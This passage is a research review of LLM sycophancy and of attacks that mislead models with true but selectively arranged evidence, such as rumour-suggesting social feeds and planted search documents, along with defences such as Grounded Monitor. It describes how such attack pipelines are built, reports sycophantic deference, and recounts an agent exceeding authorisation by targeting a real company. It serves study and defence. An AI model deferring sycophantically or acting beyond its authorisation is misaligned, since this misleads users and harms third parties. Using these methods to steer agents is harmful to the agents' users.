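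The tools for a direct test already exist. Igoe and colleagues suggest using their method to measure how much a stated conflict of interest changes a model's response to a scientific result, but they did not try it. Shao and colleagues list, among the problems to study next, cases where one party controls the order in which reports arrive. Such a test would need current models, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better on double counting than older or smaller models. None of the experiments in this section tested GPT-6 Astra or a Claude Fable model, though Igoe and colleagues used both as tools in preparing their study.

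## Experiments on sycophancy and the speaker's opinion

A sender who has run out of favourable facts can still report an opinion. If a seller sincerely believes that a box holds a diamond, "I think there's a diamond in it" is a true statement even when the box is empty. If a model gives such statements a lot of weight, a sender can steer it without lying or offering any evidence. Sycophancy is a model's shift towards the view a user expresses, beyond what the user's evidence warrants. Researchers usually trace it to training on human ratings, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

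Sycophancy is hard to measure because an opinion can be evidence. Suppose a user correctly answers 70% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question. "I believe the answer is yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and should raise a model's probability of "yes" from 50% to 70%. If the user would believe "yes" whatever the truth, perhaps out of hope, the ratio is 1 and the model's probability should not change. A researcher who only counts changed answers can't tell these two cases apart.

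In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated pressure from evidence by varying the user's second message. When a model had answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. A third version presented the same note as the user's own opinion.

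| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note | Corrected it when the note began "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

All four models gave the note less weight when it came in the user's voice, so users do not always have more influence than other sources. However, the test can't distinguish good judgement about evidence from credulity, because the notes always pointed to the right answer. A model that believed everything it read would score 100% in the last two columns.

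### The user compared with a stranger

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use a stranger's opinion as the comparison. A model reads about a situation and a piece of evidence E, then gives the probability of an outcome X. It does this once with no opinion in the prompt, once with a named stranger who believes X, and once with "I believe" in place of the stranger's name. The descriptive measure is the extra movement, in log-odds, when the opinion belongs to the user:

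log[P_user / (1 − P_user)] − log[P_stranger / (1 − P_stranger)].

The normative measure tests whether the opinion makes the model less consistent with Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues ask the same model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence with and without X, then calculate the posterior that those answers imply:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))].

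The model's error is the root-mean-square gap between P* and the posteriors it actually states. The measure is the change in that error when the prompt includes the user's opinion:

√mean[(P* − P_user)²] − √mean[(P* − P_no opinion)²].

Both measures work on questions that have no correct answer. The three tasks were predicting how a negotiation or argument would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The last column of the table expresses the user's extra effect as a probability, for a model whose estimate would be 50% given the stranger's opinion.

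| Model | Shift from the stranger's opinion (log-odds) | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% |

The comparison matters most for GPT-4o-mini. The user's opinion moved it by 0.40, but a stranger's opinion accounted for 0.32 of that. But the stranger is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who quotes only one outside opinion may seem to share it, so part of the stranger's effect may also be sycophancy.

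Whether the shift makes the model less accurate depends on where the model started. Suppose the model's own figures imply a posterior of 0.75. If it had over-updated to 0.85 and the user's agreement pushes it to 0.90, its error grows from 0.10 to 0.15. If it had under-updated to 0.60 and the same opinion pushes it to 0.70, its error shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05, but only because the user's opinion happened to offset the under-updating.

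Among answers that moved towards the user's opinion, the opinion raised the error by 0.03 to 0.21 where the model had over-updated and lowered it by 0.09 to 0.36 where it had under-updated. Across all answers, the two effects largely cancelled, and the error changed by between −0.03 and +0.06. Only the size of the increase for over-updaters is informative, because an answer that is already too high always gets worse when it rises. If models generally overreact to evidence, as Igoe and colleagues found with biology results, a user who agrees with the evidence will more often increase the error than reduce it.

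The normative measure, P*, also solves only part of the original problem. It accounts for the evidence but gives the user's opinion no weight, so a model that sensibly deferred to a knowledgeable user would appear to be making an error.

### Confidence expressed in ordinary answers

Chatbot users rarely ask for a probability, and a model can defer to them by softening its wording without changing its answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure this kind of deference in *Pander Score*. They took 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal, and had two language models write about 32 realistic prompts for each claim, from users ranging from sceptics to believers. The same two models then judged how confident each user seemed and how confident each reply sounded, by estimating what someone who sincerely wrote those words would pay for a ticket worth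 $1 if the claim were true.

For each claim, the researchers fit a line relating the reply's confidence c to the user's apparent confidence v:

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v) + error, where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)].

The intercept α captures how plausible the model finds the claim, and the slope β measures how far its reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. Suppose a model would express 50% confidence to a neutral user. With a score of 28, it would express about 40% confidence to a user who seems 20% confident and about 60% to one who seems 80% confident. With a score of 70, the figures would be about 27% and 73%.

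Botas and colleagues deal with the measurement problem by keeping evidence out of the prompts. They chose claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and discarded prompts that offered new evidence, so the ideal score is close to zero.

They also scored prompts that assign a task instead of asking a question. In one example, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. Following a user's instructions isn't always sycophantic, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only prompts where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. The table gives the scores from August 2026.

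| Model | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-1-fast | +35 | +84 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +26 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +23 | +69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23 | +71 |
| Grok-4.20 | +19 | +69 |
| Inkling | +18 | +45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +16 | +39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GPT-5.4 | +14 | +32 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +10 | +26 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
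| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | +17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4 | +12 |

Every model deferred more when the user gave an instruction. In one example, a user asked for a sign based on an overstated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the inflated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with the correct number. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a sender who won't lie can use one to convey a belief without asserting it. But many of the study's prompts state or assume doubtful claims as fact, so the scores don't isolate what a strictly truthful sender could achieve.

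A model's average score can be near zero even if it leans toward the user on some topics and away on others. On questions, Claude Fable 5 scored +17 for moral claims and −8 for contested social science, where it leaned slightly away from the user. The ranking of models is stable, but every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on questions written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Botas and colleagues also warn that a model too rigid to ever change its answers would score well.

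### Deference as a form of learning from context

That warning matters more if deferring to users and learning from evidence are closely related. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that they are. A model does in-context updating when it revises its answer using information in the prompt, such as a document or search result. On this account, sycophancy happens when this updating gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion, with or without a wish for approval.

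The researchers gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly. They then added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. The user's belief influenced the models somewhat more than a friend's did, but far less than an endorsement from a professor, a textbook or several agreeing sources. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave that source a better track record. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

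Each added sentence could have been true, since a professor can hold a mistaken view. This makes the experiment more relevant to selective presentation than most, because a sender who can choose among many experts will often find one whose mistake supports the sender's case, and can quote that expert accurately.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether models were trying to please the person reading the answer. Some prompts said the user would see the reply and might respond, while others said only a private grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on that information. This is good evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to please the current reader, but it doesn't rule out that training on human approval created a habit of deference, which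 could persist when the user isn't looking.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist better sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 may simply have been surer of its answers, so the researchers also compared each model's behavior under different system prompts. Prompts that warned only about deferring to the user made models follow other sources less too. Across the frontier models, the reductions in following users and in following other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

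The internal evidence comes from two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight w, Shapira and colleagues estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, meaning how much less likely those answers would become:

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, while general abilities barely changed. But the models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. The weights had been chosen without any examples of such sources.

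When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so a third is substantial but far from complete. Part of the mechanism may be specific to users, and a remedy could perhaps target that part.

Shapira and colleagues warn that suppressing sycophancy without accounting for this overlap could make models less responsive to good information, and they recommend measuring both. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, its unsupported changes of answer fell by 33 percentage points, but its justified corrections also fell by about 50 points. The same kind of training on questions about little-known people and things improved both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

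### Pressure over many turns

Two studies from 2026 apply pressure over a longer conversation, but both allow false statements. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had GPT-4o write misleading arguments against correct answers and present them over four turns. After each turn, a separate yes-or-no question checked whether the model had changed its answer. GPT-4o-mini kept its correct answer on 84% of general-knowledge questions but only 43% of medical ones. For Llama 3.2-3B the figures were 4% and 1.5%, and most of its changes came after only one message. Larger models were not always more resistant. On medical questions, Qwen 2.5-72B kept its correct answer 17% of the time, compared with 29% for the 7B version. Because the persuader could invent evidence, we can infer little from these results about how the models would respond to selected truths.

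*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) comes slightly closer. In its 20-turn conversations, the user opens with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, then appeals to friendship and trust or argues that the model cannot know anything because its convictions are only products of its training data. The user offers no specific evidence for the claim. All eight models tested in October 2025 eventually endorsed a false claim or declined to judge it, and so did their eight successors in February 2026. Several of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to the sceptical arguments.

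A truthful sender could use some of those arguments, since a model can't inspect the Earth directly. But that is equally true whatever shape the Earth is, so it should not change the model's answer. The study records only whether a model gave way at a given turn in at least one of five runs, and it counts suspending judgement as giving way. It therefore shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

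### When the chatbot is the truthful sender

A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead the user without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of the two claims, with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a "factual sycophant" picks a fact that supports what the user just said, if it has one.

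A naive user takes every report as a random draw. If the user voices the false claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot can truthfully support it unless both facts favour the truth, so it does so with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 instead of 0.4. If the user voices the true claim, the chatbot supports that with probability 0.84. Let p be the user's current belief in the false claim. The average number of steps towards it per round, counting each supporting fact as +1 and each opposing fact as −1, is

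0.28p − 0.68(1 − p) = 0.96p − 0.68.

This is positive once p exceeds about 0.71. Above that, the user's opinions tend to bring in more support for the falsehood, which strengthens those opinions further. In a conversation of unlimited length, about 15% of naive users would at some point become 99% sure of the false claim, compared with 0.8% if the chatbot were impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With naive users, restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced these failures but did not eliminate them, and they were detectably more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic.

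They also modelled an informed user, who knows the chatbot's possible strategies and works out how sycophantic it is during the conversation. This user failed much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Failures stay rare because a correct Bayesian's average belief can move only so far. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood cannot exceed 1 in 99. Informed users did worse with a factual sycophant than with one that could make things up, perhaps because selecting true statements leaves fewer signs of bias.

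An experiment with people supports the naive case. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then showed them further sequences. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm guesses might show 8-10-12, which fits both the mistaken guess and the actual rule. Of the participants who used this confirming chatbot, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen even numbers. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, not told to agree, the figure was 5.9%.

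## Attacks on AI agents that use only true material

An attacker who can influence what an AI agent reads may be able to mislead it using only true material. Researchers have tested two such attacks. In the first, a language model reads a social media feed in which someone has arranged true posts to suggest a rumour. In the second, a search agent (a model that looks things up before it answers) finds true pages about a slightly different question.

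### Suggesting a rumour with true posts

A team based mainly at the University of Liverpool describes the first attack in two papers. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the attack, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of why it works.

The November paper sets three conditions for a successful attack. For a rumour h*, a body of evidence E and a feed of posts made from it:

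- every post is consistent with the facts;
- E ⊭ h*, meaning that the evidence does not establish the rumour;
- the model accepts h* after reading the feed.

The July paper's condition was that the model assigns a higher probability to a fabricated explanation H_f than to the real one H_r, or P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E). The newer version covers more cases because it concerns claims that the evidence doesn't establish, some of which may be true.

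The rumours come from Twitter discussions of six news events in 2014 and 2015: the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, the siege of a Sydney café, the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, a shooting in Ottawa, the Germanwings plane crash, and Vladimir Putin's temporary disappearance from public view. Both papers list 1,090 target rumours and 4,950 tweets to use as evidence.

Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini build each feed. A "Writer" uses the evidence to draft a narrative that makes the rumour plausible without stating it as fact. An "Editor" cuts the draft into short posts and orders them, for example by putting a clarifying detail after a suggestive one. A "Director" checks each post against the evidence, scores how strongly the posts together suggest the rumour, and sends weak versions back for revision. The researchers first show the attacked model only the feed and ask what it concludes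 happened. They then show it the rumour and ask for a verdict.

One target was the false claim that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The gunmen had already killed people inside the building. The feed had seven posts. The early ones described the start of the attack and Merabet's presence outside, and later ones mentioned his death and a hashtag in his honour. None of them gave the order of the deaths. The model inferred that order from where Merabet appeared in the story, and concluded with a confidence of 0.92 that "the timeline of posts indicates Merabet was the first casualty".

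Twelve people died in the attack, so a reader who knows only that Merabet was one of them should start with a one-in-twelve probability that he died first. To justify a probability of 0.92, the posts would have to be about 127 times as likely to appear if he died first as if he did not. Meeting the gunmen early is some evidence, but it is far weaker than that, and it counts for less if someone chose the posts to suggest the conclusion.

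Hu and colleagues call this error narrative overfitting. The model supplies a missing link between true fragments, then treats the link as proven by them. Unlike in persuasion by interpretation, described earlier, the sender never proposes the explanation.

### How fourteen models responded

The table gives each model's acceptance rate, the share of runs in which it endorsed the rumour. The average was 74.4% for the proprietary models and 70.3% for the open-weight ones. (The July paper gives 70.6% for the second group, but the rates it lists average 70.3%.)

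| Proprietary model | Acceptance | Open-weight model | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.5% | DeepSeek-R1-14B | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1% | Qwen2.5-14B | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | | |
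| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | | |

The two papers report the same acceptance rates for every model and event, so the November paper doesn't independently confirm the original result.

It also compares how three small models judged the rumours with and without a feed. The models called 6% to 20% of the rumours true when asked to rely on their own knowledge, and 57% to 89% true when given the feed. The feeds therefore caused most of the acceptance.

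Replacing the real names in a finished feed with invented ones made almost no difference to acceptance. But when the researchers changed the names in the evidence and generated new feeds from it, acceptance fell to between 37% and 64%. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1-mini writes more persuasively about events it recognises, though the experiment didn't test this.

Another test, on the Charlie Hebdo rumours, removed parts of the procedure. The full version achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 69.7% without the Editor's ordering and 63.5% without the Director's revisions. When one model did everything from a single prompt, acceptance was only 26.8%. That version also used far fewer model calls, so the gap may be due more to repeated revision than to the division into roles. Ordering seems to have contributed less than choosing and rewording the material.

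### Votes and reviewers

Asking several agents may not catch such mistakes. Hu and colleagues took the verdicts of five copies of a model that had read the same feed and counted the rumour as accepted if at least three endorsed it. Acceptance ranged from 59.6% to 75.0% across the four model families.

Voting removes errors that differ between voters, but here the copies mostly made the same errors. If each copy had independently accepted each rumour with probability 0.744, a majority would have accepted 89% of the rumours. The actual acceptance rates were close to those of single models, which suggests that some feeds persuaded nearly every copy and others persuaded few.

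The researchers then added a judge, which read the original feed and all five reports and still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. But the judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8% when it read the feeds itself. The result shows that a susceptible model remains susceptible when it reviews other models' work. It may not apply to a stronger reviewer, or to one with access to evidence outside the feed.

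### Removing the most influential post

To find out which posts persuade, Hu and colleagues showed six open-weight models one post at a time and measured how far each post moved the model's belief in the rumour. They then deleted the post with the strongest individual effect from the full feed. The test used a separate collection of 223 attack feeds about 37 rumours, chosen because the feeds had already persuaded another model.

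Deleting the strongest post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for deleting a random post. These percentages are out of all 223 feeds, including those the model had not accepted. Among feeds the model had accepted, deleting the strongest post reversed between 8% and 48% of verdicts, depending on the model. So in most cases the remaining posts were enough to sustain the conclusion.

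Posts also lost much of their influence outside their original story. When the researchers inserted the strongest posts into ordinary reporting about the same event, average belief in the target barely changed (log-odds rose by 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). A filter that checked posts one by one would therefore have trouble finding the persuasive ones, since a post's persuasiveness depends on what surrounds it.

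The posts in an attack feed also tend to vary more in their individual effects than those in ordinary reporting. Hu and colleagues tested whether this variation could reveal an attack. When an attack feed was paired with an ordinary one, the attack feed varied more 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers built synthetic worlds in which they knew every fact. A world might consist of events in a known order, with each fragment of evidence showing that one event came before another. If the fragments show that A came before B and B before C, then A came before C. If they show only that A came before B and C before D, the order of A and D remains unknown, although a smooth narrative may suggest that A came first.

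In these worlds, narratives that established their conclusion produced as much variation as misleading ones, and in one model clearly more. The researchers set an alarm at a level that only a tenth of short, plain fragment lists exceeded. Misleading narratives set it off 73% to 100% of the time, and valid ones 81% to 100%. Strong evidence and a strong false hint can move a model in the same way, so a monitor can't tell them apart by the movement alone.

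The three models tested on valid narratives accepted at least 96% of the narratives' conclusions. The paper does not report matching acceptance rates for the misleading narratives in these worlds. Those rates would have been the clearest measure of the attack, because nobody could dispute which conclusions the evidence supported.

### Rumours that may be true

The Twitter rumours are harder to score. They come from a dataset described in *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018), where journalists labelled each rumour true, false or unverified. The attack targets include both false and unverified rumours. For each of the six events, the number of targets in the attack papers equals the combined number of false and unverified discussion threads in the dataset. Of these threads, 402 are false and 688 (63%) are unverified.

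A model that accepts an unverified rumour may be right. One of the July paper's examples is the claim that the Ottawa gunman was a Canadian convert to Islam. The paper marks this as untrue, but the gunman, Michael Zehaf-Bibeau, was both Canadian and a convert. The November paper uses the same example and labels it only as a rumour.

The unverified rumours probably don't explain the high rates, though. Models accepted about 80% of the listed targets in the Sydney siege, where 61% are false, and about two-thirds in Ferguson, where 97% are unverified. If models were mainly accepting claims that happened to be true, we would expect the rate to be higher in Ferguson.

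The experiment also seems to have used fewer than 1,090 targets. Ten of the fourteen published rates for the Putin event are multiples of one-thirtieth, which is what five runs on six rumours would produce, and the other four fit if a few of the thirty runs are missing. The fractions for the other events similarly point to 35, 33, 40, 33 and 11 rumours, for a total of 158. Weighting the events by these rumour counts reproduces every model's overall rate to within half a percentage point, whereas weighting them by the 1,090 listed targets would give GPT-4.1 a rate of 61% instead of the reported 66%. The November paper uses a set of 158 deduplicated rumours in a later experiment, so 1,090 is probably the number of discussion threads before the researchers merged those about the same rumour. A sample of 158 is still large enough to show a strong effect, but the results for the Putin event would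 rest on six rumours.

The posts may not all have been true. About 80% of the tweets available as evidence carry the label "non-rumour", which Kochkina and colleagues use for everything that isn't an unverified claim, so the label doesn't mean that anyone confirmed the content. The Director, the same small model that was trying to make the posts persuasive, also checked them against these tweets. In the set of 158, a classifier later judged that 6.3% of the feeds contained a post that would establish the rumour by itself if accurate. Where the rumour is false, such a post must be false too. The classifier may have made mistakes, but some of the feeds probably broke the rule against false statements.

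The question put to the models also makes the results hard to interpret. According to the November paper, the model had to say whether the feed supported the rumour, and could answer only true or false. Neither answer is fully justified for an unverified rumour, so a model might reasonably choose "true" as the better guess, or mean only that the posts point that way. The July paper instead describes the question as whether the model believes the rumour, which would make acceptance a more serious error.

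The second of the three formal conditions is also very demanding if read literally. In the earlier diamond example, a buyer who hears eight signs should be 93% confident that the box holds a diamond, even after allowing for the seller's selection. But the signs don't logically establish that it does, so by this standard the buyer's belief would count as a successful attack whether or not the box held a diamond. A better test of reasoning would compare the model's confidence with the probability that the evidence warrants.

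Similarly, a high figure for high-confidence acceptance doesn't always mean that the model was confident in the rumour. The figure counts runs in which the model accepted the rumour and had given its own earlier report a confidence of at least 0.8, but that report could concern a different claim.

Finally, the attacker controlled everything the model read. Real feeds mix an attacker's posts with other people's, including corrections. The July paper lists the lack of such counter-narratives as a limitation.

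### Older models and the effect of reasoning

All the open-weight models tested have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The newest model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, had by far the lowest acceptance rate. Across three generations of Claude's smallest model, acceptance fell from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4%. Within the GPT-4.1 family, larger models had lower acceptance rates. These trends suggest that current frontier models would have acceptance rates below the 74% average, but only testing them would show how far below.

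The July paper draws a different conclusion, stating in its abstract that "stronger reasoning capabilities increase susceptibility". In one of the two comparisons it relies on, the DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, accepted more rumours than Qwen2.5 models of the same size, by 12 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 5 points at 14 billion. But the two families also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The paper acknowledges that the proprietary models show the opposite trend, and suggests that this is because they have better safety training.

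The second comparison told two models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo rumours.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 74.9% | 81.7% |

These figures come from the November paper. The July paper gives 77.0% as DeepSeek-R1-7B's direct rate, but its own results list that score for the 14-billion-parameter model. If each rate comes from about 175 runs, as the fractions suggest, the increases are about 5 and 12 extra acceptances. Both increases could be due to chance, especially since the five runs on each rumour tend to agree.

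In the November paper, Hu and colleagues say only that asking these two models to reason did not prevent unsupported conclusions. The evidence supports this narrower claim, which also fits the order experiments, where reasoning only sometimes changed how models weighed evidence.

### True answers to neighbouring questions

A simpler attack gives a search agent a true answer to a slightly different question. Suppose a user asks which film officially won Best Picture in a year when the presenters first read out the wrong title. A web page might truthfully state which film was first announced as the winner. An agent that doesn't notice the difference will give the wrong film and cite an accurate source. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) named the error after the agent's failure to check what its evidence is about.

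The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks that test search or difficult reasoning. For each question, they had GPT-5.4 write a close variant with a different answer, then created documents that correctly answered the variant. An agent searched for the answer to the original question with these documents mixed into its results. The table shows the agent's accuracy with and without them.

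| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | 69.3% → 52.0% | 65.0% → 52.7% | 74.3% → 71.0% |
| GAIA | 66.0% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 53.3% | 62.3% → 57.0% |
| BrowseComp+ | 27.0% → 19.3% | 31.7% → 22.0% | 43.0% → 52.3% |
| HLE | 28.7% → 26.7% | 30.7% → 24.3% | 46.7% → 44.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 17.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.7 to 24.0. In the attacked runs, agents gave the answer to the neighbouring question between 5% and 36% of the time. They might have given some of those answers without the attack, because a closely related answer is a natural mistake, but that wouldn't explain the loss of accuracy.

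Gemini 3 Flash may have resisted the attack more because it rarely opened the planted documents than because it read carefully. In a sample of 100 XBench questions, search results showed both Gemini and Tongyi text from the planted documents every time, but Tongyi opened at least one of these documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two.

True evidence about the wrong question can also help. On BrowseComp+, Gemini became more accurate after the documents were added, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue. Tongyi, asked for a chemical compound's database number, found a planted document giving a molecular weight of 325.8. It rejected the weight as the answer but used it as a clue, searching for a compound with that weight, and returned the wrong compound's database number.

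Repetition seems to make the attack stronger. In one test, Tongyi received ten planted records for each question. Its accuracy was 49.5% when all ten answered the same neighbouring question and 73.0% when they answered several different ones. Zhang and colleagues don't give its accuracy on these questions without planted records, so the variety may have reduced the harm or may have supplied useful clues. Tongyi also adopted the neighbouring answer 15% of the time when planted evidence appeared late in a search, compared with 9% when it appeared early, but with 100 questions in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

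Unlike the diamond seller's attack, this one gives the agent everything it needs to avoid the mistake, because the document shows which question it answers. The agent doesn't have to work out what someone left out or why. Even so, when the researchers told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's constraints fixed and state exactly what each source supported, the share of runs in which it gave the neighbouring answer fell only from 20.7% to 14.3%. Its accuracy under attack hardly improved, from 52.0% to 53.7%.

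### Why fact-checkers miss half-truths

Many automated fact-checkers split a text into separate claims and compare each one with a reliable source. The feeds in the rumour experiments are designed to pass such a check, since the Director rejects any post that fails one. A stricter checker might have caught some of the doubtful posts, but it would have passed a feed whose posts were all accurate.

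Even a one-sentence half-truth can pass a fact-check. Suppose a city had 1,000 burglaries in the year before a new mayor took office, 1,300 in the mayor's first year and 1,170 in the second. The mayor says, "Burglaries fell by 10% last year." This matches official statistics, but burglaries are still 17% higher than in the year before the mayor took office. To catch the half-truth, a fact-checker has to guess what the mayor wants people to conclude, then look for evidence against that conclusion as well as checking the sentence itself.

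Human fact-checkers routinely identify claims that are accurate but misleading. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates a statement "Half True" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details. The rumour dataset's only labels are true, false and unverified, so a system trained to choose among them cannot report that a claim is both accurate and misleading.

Checking the logic of each step catches some of these errors. If a model writes that Merabet was present early and died, and therefore died first, a checker can detect that the conclusion doesn't follow. The checker has to examine the model's reasoning, because the posts contain no argument. Grounded Monitor, the defence proposed in the November paper, checks for this kind of missing support.

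Omission is harder to catch because the reasoning can be correct at every step. The naive diamond buyer makes no arithmetic mistake, and a checker given only the seller's speech can't detect the signs he left out.

A checker with access to the rest of the evidence can do better. Hu and colleagues sorted their 223 successful attack feeds by how the original record refuted the rumour. The record explicitly contradicted the rumour in 85 cases and included a later correction in another 100. Only the remaining 38 required inference. A checker searching for evidence against the rumour could therefore, in principle, have found a direct refutation for 83% of these feeds. Such a search would help less while an event is still unfolding and nobody has yet published a correction.

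### Products already in use

None of the three attack papers documents anyone using these methods against a deployed product. The rumour experiments took place in a simulated social network. Zhang and colleagues ran real Google searches for three of their benchmarks but themselves added the planted documents to the results, because publishing them could have contaminated future tests. Their study therefore shows what an agent does after finding such a page, but not whether a search engine would rank the page highly enough for an agent to find it.

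Hu and colleagues name two existing products that could be attacked: Grok Bot, which searches posts on X and assembles accounts of events, and Reddit's AI search, which summarises posts and comments. They tested neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sellers could write accurate product pages that closely match a common request but fail one of its conditions. For example, an agent asked for a waterproof jacket under $100 might recommend one that costs $120. A company could also publish true pages close to public benchmark questions to lower a competitor's scores.

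The closest real incident had no attacker. Hu and colleagues recount it from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise with a fictional target came across a real company with a similar name, whose systems it could reach from the exercise network. The agent inferred from the name and the network access that the company was part of the exercise. Both observations were accurate, but neither showed that anyone had authorised the agent to treat the company as a target.

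## Trials of defences

A useful defence lowers the receiver's belief in a conclusion when a sender has selected evidence to mislead, and leaves it unchanged when the evidence is presented honestly. A trial needs to test both cases, because a model that accepts nothing would pass a test that used only misleading evidence. Several of the trials below test only the misleading case. This section covers defences that change what the receiver reads or how it was trained. Other defences include scepticism about what a sender leaves out, an opposing debater, and a vote among copies of a model.

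### A warning that no single post proves the claim

Hu and colleagues designed Grounded Monitor to defend against their rumour attack. Before a model gives its verdict on a rumour, GPT-4.1-mini labels each post in the feed by how it relates to the rumour. Suppose the rumour is that several attackers coordinated the Ottawa shooting. A post in which police confirm this "grounds" the rumour, meaning it would establish the rumour by itself if accurate. A report of gunfire at two places within minutes is "abductive", because it makes the rumour plausible without establishing it. A police statement that one gunman acted alone "undermines" the rumour, and advice to stay indoors is "irrelevant".

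The monitor then calculates how hard the feed pushes the rumour. For n posts, of which g ground it, a are abductive and u undermine it,

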